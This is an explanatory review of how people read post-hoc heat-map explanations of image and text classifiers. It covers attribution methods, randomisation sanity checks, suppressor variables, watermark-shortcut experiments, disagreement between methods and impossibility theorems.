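# Human judgement in reading post-hoc explanations of classifiers

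## What a heat map shows and what it leaves to the reader

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or an email, to one of several classes. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled with the right class, called training data. A learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The trained classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and nobody can read the reason for a score directly from those units.

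A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's decision that a separate procedure produces afterwards, without changing the classifier. It is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map. An attribution method scores each part of the input (a pixel, a patch, a word) for its contribution to the classifier's output, and software draws the scores as colours over the input. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, heat maps are the most widely used form of explanation in their field. A radiologist might see one as a warm-coloured patch over a lung scan.

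A user reaches a verdict on a classifier through several steps, and each can go wrong. An attribution method first turns the classifier's computation into a map, which may misrepresent that computation. Some maps, for instance, follow the edges in a picture more closely than anything the classifier has learned. The user then reads the map and supplies a reason for the marked region, such as "it recognised the tumour by its ragged border". Based on that reason, the user accepts the decision, rejects it, or approves the classifier for use. Only the map is computed. The reason and the verdict draw on the user's experience and on what the user expects a good classifier to use.

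### How attribution methods score an input

Below, $x$ is the input, $x_p$ is one part of it, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the class in question.

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from linear classifiers, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The map is therefore

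$$h_p = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would affect the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a derivative measures which change would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

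Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the score itself. The procedure starts at the output and works back through the layers. Each unit $k$ passes its share of the score, its relevance $R_k$, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

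$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $k$. Because each unit passes on exactly what it received, the scores at the input add up to the classifier's output: $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. The denominator can come close to zero. A common remedy is to add a small constant to it, but the scores then add up to $f(x)$ only approximately.

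LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut a picture into patches of similar pixels (or a text into words), grey out random selections of them, and run the classifier on every altered copy. They then look for the linear function $g$ that best reproduces the results, with more weight on copies that resemble the original:

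$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches were kept in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close the copy is to the original. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of patches $g$ may use (ten in their image example) so that a person can understand the result.

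Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the score over each grid to get one weight per grid, add up the weighted grids, and set negative values to zero (the function ReLU does this last step):

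$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th grid and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture, which gives a Grad-CAM blob its soft outline. The map never shows evidence against the class because the last step removes it.

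Readers cannot always tell from a method's name which computation produced a map. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the kind of feature maps Grad-CAM normally uses, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to them has to choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found that most did not fully describe how they had adapted it.

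### A worked example

Suppose a classifier for pneumonia uses only three features of a chest X-ray: how cloudy the lungs are, how sharp the outline of the diaphragm is, and whether one hospital's metal tag is visible in the corner. The classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products. If the total exceeds zero, it outputs "pneumonia". The tag has a positive weight because that hospital happened to send in most of the pneumonia cases in the training data.

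| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution (value × weight) | Rescaled | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness of the lungs | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | pale red |
| Sharpness of the diaphragm | 0.25 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | pale blue |
| Hospital tag | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | deep red |
| Sum | | | 2 | | |

The total is 2, so the output is "pneumonia". The contributions in a linear classifier are directly visible, and layer-wise relevance propagation extends the same idea to networks, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes. To colour the map, one divides the contributions by their largest absolute value, so that they all lie between −1 and 1, and paints positive values red and negative values blue. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses this colour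 scheme. Dividing discards the size of the total, so a patient whose contributions were a tenth as large, and whose score was barely above zero, would get exactly the same colours.

The methods disagree even on an input of three numbers. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights, so a gradient map ranks the diaphragm highest, at 4, and rates the tag and the cloudiness equally, at 2. LIME recovers the contributions 1, −1 and 2 if a removed feature counts as zero and the fit may use all three features.

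Requiring the scores to add up to the output does not single out one map either. Bach and colleagues showed, again for a linear classifier, that one can divide the total in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Here that gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which also add up to 2, but the diaphragm is now red although it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues considered this division unrealistic for many problems. All of these maps are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a reader cannot tell from the colours alone what each one measures.

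### What the finished map leaves out

A heat map over a photograph marks places without naming features, so the reader has to work out what about a place mattered. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) discuss a picture that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, above all its black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape or both, and maps for other birds almost always mark the head or upper body as well.

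Achtibat and colleagues then split the map by the network's internal channels and collected, for each channel, the pictures in which that channel mattered most. In this analysis, the most relevant feature for the prediction was a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's body, which a reader of the ordinary map would probably not have named. The method leaves less for the reader to interpret, but the researchers still had to name the patterns ("red spot", "black eyes") themselves, and they say they did so subjectively.

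Rudin (2018) makes the same complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, using a picture of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither can explain why the network chose the dog. Some methods are less open to this complaint than others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show that some gradient-based maps for the two animals are nearly identical, whereas Grad-CAM marks only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". But they concede that the Grad-CAM map is coarse and leaves it unclear why the network calls this particular cat a tiger cat.

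A heat map usually doesn't show which comparison it explains. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the texture of the fur may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. A reader with the wrong comparison in mind can therefore misread a correct map. Some properties also have no location to mark. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

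The map also doesn't show how the output would change if the region were changed. In the X-ray example a reader can work this out, since removing the tag lowers the score by 2 to 0, which is too low for "pneumonia". In a neural network the parts of the input interact, so a patch's share of the score need not equal the drop in the score when the patch is removed. A gradient holds only for tiny changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) note in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that layer-wise relevance propagation explains the output, not how it varies. LIME does try out changes, but it summarises them in a linear function, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear summary where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. An intervention test measures the effect directly by changing the input,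 for example by removing the tag, and recording how the output changes.

A heat map also explains the classifier's output for only one input. A linear classifier gives a feature the same weight every time, but the features that matter to a non-linear classifier can differ from input to input. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. A reader who has seen ten maps that highlight sails therefore has limited grounds for predicting what the eleventh will highlight.

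Whether the classifier's reason is sound depends on the task, which no attribution formula includes. For example, a classifier that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds may rely on the background. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that the background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but is the relevant feature if the aim is to classify them by habitat. A heat map that highlights the background would therefore count against the classifier under the first aim and in its favour under the second.

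Sometimes readers already know enough to interpret an explanation easily. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who knows what a message header is can tell that these words have nothing to do with religion. The training data confirmed this: "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The reader has to supply much more when a heat map highlights a patch of lung tissue, because the patch, unlike a word, has no established meaning.

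Samek and colleagues warned early on that "a heatmap always represents the classifier's view", and that it need not match human intuition or fall on the object of interest. One of their examples is a handwritten 3. The missing stroke on the left distinguishes it from an 8, so a good map marks the blank paper there, which may look like a mistake to someone who expects ink to matter. They add that a classifier trained without any 3s could not have learned that the gap was important. The map therefore depends on training data that its reader may never have seen.

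In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, a study with gastroenterologists, one doctor found heat maps useful for checking whether clinicians and the classifier focus on the same area. Another participant objected that classifiers do not necessarily interpret images as doctors do, so this comparison could make the explanations less useful in the clinic. The objection is a good one, because a mismatch may mean that the classifier is at fault, but it may equally mean that the classifier has found evidence the doctor does not use.

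### Faithful, plausible, and right for the wrong reason

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. It can be either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the computation would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation.

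They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users. A system could highlight random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

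Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation has to be. Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, since it would then be equal to the classifier and make the classifier superfluous, and that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one can trust neither them nor the classifier. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends classifiers that people can understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but they call for measures of how faithful a method is, which would show whether it is faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs. Their position leaves room for heat maps that have been tested in this way. They also caution that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing.

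The next term, "shortcut", concerns the classifier rather than the explanation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, like the hospital tag above. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Training does little to discourage shortcuts, because the learning procedure receives inputs and labels but no indication of how to get from one to the other. In one real case, some chest X-ray classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the drains that doctors insert to treat it.

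A classifier that gets right answers by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the faces of the people questioning it. One of the best-known examples is a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture.

A faithful heat map of a Clever Hans classifier should look implausible, with the colour on the drain instead of the lung, and this can expose the shortcut. An unfaithful map of the same classifier may put the colour on the lung. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls this arguably the more worrying outcome, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

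### Two judgements from one map

People use heat maps to judge whether a particular decision is right and whether the classifier is fit for use. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish these as trusting a prediction and trusting a model. The two judgements can differ. The patient in the worked example may well have pneumonia, which would make the decision right, but the classifier is still unfit because it would give identical lungs a score of 0 at a hospital without the tag. Conversely, a classifier that relies on all the proper features will still get some cases wrong.

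Deciding whether to act on a prediction and deciding whether a classifier is fit for use also require different knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose program predicts that a patient has flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To decide whether to act on the prediction, the doctor can compare this list with what he or she knows about flu and the patient. Whether the classifier is fit for use depends on the inputs it will receive later, and on whether the features it relies on will still be associated with the label in those inputs.

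High accuracy does not show that a classifier is worth using, because developers often measure it on data from the same source as the training data, with the same shortcuts in it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. They propose judging a classifier as a whole by explaining a set of decisions chosen to be representative and to avoid repetition. This is more work for the reader than a single map, because the reader has to supply a reason for every map in the set and then decide from those reasons whether the classifier is worth using.

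## How much of a heat map comes from the classifier

The picture, the classifier and the attribution method all shape a heat map. A reader who wants to judge the classifier needs to know how much of the map is due to it. If a different classifier would have produced much the same map, the map mostly reflects the picture, and even an experienced reader can learn little about the classifier from it. Researchers have therefore kept the picture fixed, changed the classifier, and measured how much the map changes.

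### Replacing what the network has learned

The best-known experiment of this kind is the model randomisation test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until no learned weights were left. After each step they computed a new heat map for the same picture. If a method is useful for finding faults in a classifier, its map for the randomised network should be very different from its map for the trained one.

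Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and so did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives crisp, attractive pictures.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

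$$h_p = (x_p - \bar{x}_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha$$

When Adebayo and colleagues drew these maps ignoring sign, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. So the classifier mainly affected which pixels were positive and which were negative. The outline came from the factor $x_p - \bar{x}_p$, which is the picture itself.

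The architecture of the network can also put edges into a map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In an even region the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge this pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier, produced pictures strikingly like some of the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who take such edges for an explanation risk confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

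In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained networks to memorise them. Such a network does no better than chance on new digits because it has learned nothing about what a handwritten 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

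### The dispute over the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned whether the test can rank methods. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may well mark it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect.

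Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first group. Guided backpropagation now marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Plain gradients did the same, so the test no longer separated the two methods. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it cannot tell methods apart.

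Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) went further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and argued that the test rewards noise. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure random noise the covariance is zero, so the similarity is close to zero, and the test counts this as a pass. Gradient maps of deep networks are themselves noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

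They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

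Binder and colleagues also covered image regions in the order each method ranked them and measured how the classifier's score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation were substantially more faithful than the gradient methods that do better on the randomisation test. Several of the researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation and so had a stake in the result, but the point about noise still holds.

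The original finding has held up better for methods that compute ordinary gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 re-run of the test, found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. A method whose maps do not change on a task where they ought to is useless for checking a classifier on that task. A change shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way, and it may be only in the noise.

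### A feature that scores high and says nothing about the label

A map can depend entirely on the classifier and still mislead its reader about the data. Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia using two measurements from an X-ray. The first, $x_1$, is the brightness of a patch of lung, which depends on the disease (the signal) and on how strongly the film was exposed (the noise). The second, $x_2$, is the brightness of an empty corner of the film, which depends on the exposure alone:

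$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

Let the signal be 1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in healthy ones, and let the noise be 3 or −3, equally often in both groups. The best classifier is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, because the subtraction cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor. It contains no information about the label by itself, but it helps remove noise from another feature that does.

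| Patient | Signal | Noise | Contribution of the lung ($x_1$) | Contribution of the corner ($-x_2$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pneumonia | 1 | 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| B, pneumonia | 1 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| C, healthy | −1 | 3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

On patient A's map, the lung is deep red and the corner is strongly blue. A reader would naturally conclude that something in the corner counts against pneumonia. Patient B has the same disease and the same total, but the colours on the map are reversed. Patient C is healthy, but the map shows a red lung and a blue corner, like patient A's.

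A reader who knows about shortcuts might make a worse mistake. Hospital tags sit in the empty corners of X-rays, so this reader might take strong colour there as a sign that the classifier relies on a tag. This would be a false alarm, where a heat map suggests a shortcut that the classifier does not use. If the developers then cropped out the corner and classified by the sign of $x_1$ alone, they would get only half the cases right.

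An intervention test would not explain why the classifier uses the corner either. Setting $x_2$ to zero for patient A changes the output from 1 to 4, which shows only that the classifier does use it. To find out why, one has to compare the corner's brightness in sick and healthy patients, and the map does not contain that data.

Most common methods share this behaviour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that, for linear classifiers, the scores of gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the classifier's weights, and a useful suppressor has a nonzero weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-feature problem and finds that several methods cannot give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. Looking only at the highest-scoring features does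 not generally help, because the suppressor can be among them, as it is for patient B.

Whether this is a fault in the methods depends on what one wants from them. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label, and many popular methods do badly by that definition. But the maps in the table are faithful, since the classifier does subtract the corner. The error is the reader's inference that the corner is informative about the disease because the classifier uses it.

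### Cats, dogs and a watermark

*Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) most directly addresses how much of a heat map comes from the classifier. It starts from the Clever Hans classifier for horses. A heat map had marked the photographer's tag, which turned out to be a shortcut. People concluded that heat maps reveal shortcuts, but nobody had checked whether the map would have marked the tag even if the classifier hadn't used it.

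To find out, they took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In one, a translucent white watermark (a logo with some text) appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermark. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split.

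The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats. Each number can be read as the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermark in the training data | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on 50% of both | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
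| 50% of both | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The drop from 92.3% to 79.0% in the top row shows that these networks used the watermark as a shortcut. The networks in the middle row did about equally well regardless of the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for every test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They used integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), deconvolution, which is the forerunner of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP. The last of these is a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method that scores a feature by how much the output changes on average when the feature joins different combinations of the others. For each map they divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark area by the average score over the whole picture, ignoring signs:

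$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{mean of } |h_p| \text{ over the watermark}}{\text{mean of } |h_p| \text{ over the picture}}$$

A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice the score of an average pixel. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that used the shortcut. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

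| Watermark in the training data | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| 50% of both | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The ratio was between 0.99 and 1.24 for the same pictures without the watermark. A simple edge filter, which uses no classifier, gave 1.79 on the watermarked pictures.

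Across all the pictures and networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut during training or had appeared equally often in each class explained 2% to 3%. A person looking at one of these maps would see a highlighted watermark in every case and would have almost no way of telling which network had learned to use it. The highlighting was strongest for the networks trained without watermarks.

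In another experiment, Clark and colleagues changed only how the computer stores the pictures, using 0 for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest instead of the usual reverse. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them performed just as well. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now got less relative importance than the same area without a watermark, whichever data the network was trained on. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks, and no visible shift either way for those trained without. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark more strongly, even though LRP-αβ and LRP-ε are both variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

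This may be because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with an all-zero baseline a pixel stored as a number near zero can get hardly any score. Adebayo and colleagues had noted that LRP-ε also behaves roughly like a product of gradient and input. An arbitrary choice of number format can therefore determine whether a reader sees a highlighted watermark.

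A companion experiment with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles used overall brightness as the shortcut. Networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles dropped from 96.8% to 64.3% accuracy when brightness no longer matched the class. But every explanation method except deconvolution assigned importance to the brightness channel mostly according to how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

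These results are strong evidence against reading a highlighted watermark as a learned shortcut, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that the maps depend little on the classifier. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared in the test pictures (the bottom row of the first table), so the watermark affected their scores and a faithful map should mark it. The networks trained on the balanced data may have used the parts of the watermark that don't cover the animal as a suppressor, to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. That would produce positive and negative scores that cancel out, and dropping the signs hides this. In the randomisation test, the signs were also the part of the map that responded most to the classifier.

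The study is also limited to one watermark design (in fixed and varying positions), one simple type of network for each task, and the default settings of each method. The difference between shortcut and balanced training was small but statistically very clear, and it went in the expected direction for all five methods. Clark and colleagues accept that what the network learned has some effect on the heat maps.

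### Averaging over many maps

An earlier study found a much larger effect of training. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They varied the share of zebra pictures with a watermark between networks but tested every network on the same set of watermarked pictures. A segmentation program divided each picture into named parts, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. The researchers averaged the heat map scores over each part's pixels, ranked the parts in each picture, and averaged the ranks over all the pictures.

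The watermark moved up the ranking as its share in the training data grew. It stood out clearly once about 15% of the zebra pictures carried it, or 7.5% of all training pictures. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3 out of 12, although accuracy on clean and watermarked pictures differed by only 3.6%. As the share rose further, the rank levelled off at about 1.5 and the difference in accuracy grew to 50%, when the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse.

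The test pictures were the same throughout, so their appearance cannot explain the rise. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens compared two networks that recognised actions such as climbing and diving. In the first network's training pictures, climbers appeared only on rock walls and divers only under water. The second network was trained on more varied pictures, and its maps gave more weight to the person and generally less to the rock or the water.

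This seems to contradict the watermark study, in which networks that had never seen a watermark marked it most strongly. This may be partly because the two studies handle signs differently. Hinns and Martens average the scores within a part before dropping the sign, whereas Clark and colleagues drop the sign of each pixel's score. If an unfamiliar object produces strong scores in both directions, as it could, they would cancel in Hinns and Martens's measure but count fully in Clark and colleagues' measure. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same networks.

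Both studies find some effect of training on the maps, but they do so by averaging over many pictures and comparing several networks. A radiologist with one scan and one classifier can do neither. Hinns and Martens note that an average score means little without something to compare it with. They also included "watermark" in the list of parts to look for, so their method, as used there, depended on someone already suspecting the shortcut.

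### When two methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree, so comparing several may not show which parts of a map to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

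Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest takes the $k$ highest-scoring features of each explanation, ignoring signs, and computes the share they have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The researchers compared six methods on news texts, photographs and tables of personal data. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words.

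On photographs, how well two methods agreed depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, both score whole regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, score single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. A viewer would probably notice less disagreement than the pixel figure suggests, because two maps can mark the same object and still rank its thousands of pixels differently. The high correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP is also weak evidence that either is accurate, because KernelSHAP works much like LIME and could easily share its errors.

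In another study, 25 participants, about half of them from industry, looked at pairs of explanations for a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they had to say which they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and the product of gradient and input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it had been published. Another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better.

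A user who chooses by intuition picks the more plausible map, but the experiment gave no evidence that this map was also the more faithful one. This also defeats the purpose of looking at a map, because a user who discards every explanation that conflicts with their expectations will never learn from one that those expectations were wrong.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their daily work. Half resolved them with personal rules of thumb, and 36% had no way to resolve them. Only 14% proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

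### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that certain reasonable mathematical conditions do not guarantee what many users want from an attribution method. Integrated gradients and SHAP have often seemed the best candidates for a trustworthy method because they provably satisfy these conditions.

The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs: $\sum_p h_p = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\bar{x})]$. It is linear if, whenever the classifier is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorems also assume that the classifier could be almost any function, which is realistic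 for neural networks of moderate size, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a classifier has one input, the brightness of a hospital tag on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0, where the classifier's output is 0. In the X-ray at hand, the brightness is 0.5 and the output is 1. With only one feature, a complete method must give it a score of 1. But at least three kinds of classifier fit this description:

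- The output rises steadily with brightness, so a brighter tag would raise it.
- The output climbs to 2 at a brightness of 0.25 and then falls, passing 1 at 0.5, so a brighter tag would lower it.
- The output climbs to 1 at a brightness of 0.25 and stays there, so a slightly brighter or darker tag would make no difference.

The score is the same in all three cases, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any input, any feature and any two kinds of behaviour a user might want to distinguish. Suppose the user has a rule such as "if the tag scores above 0.2, the classifier is sensitive to small changes in it". Let the sensitivity be the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to catch classifiers that are sensitive in this way, and the specificity the rate at which it is guaranteed to clear those that are not. Then

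$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the map achieves exactly 1, with a half for each.

The theorem has limits. The score in the example correctly gives the difference between this tag and no tag, but it fails as a guide to smaller changes. When several features interact, the score can get even that first difference wrong, because the method has to divide their joint effect among them. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack either property. For small enough changes, the plain gradient always gives the right answer. And a guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible classifier, which training might never produce.

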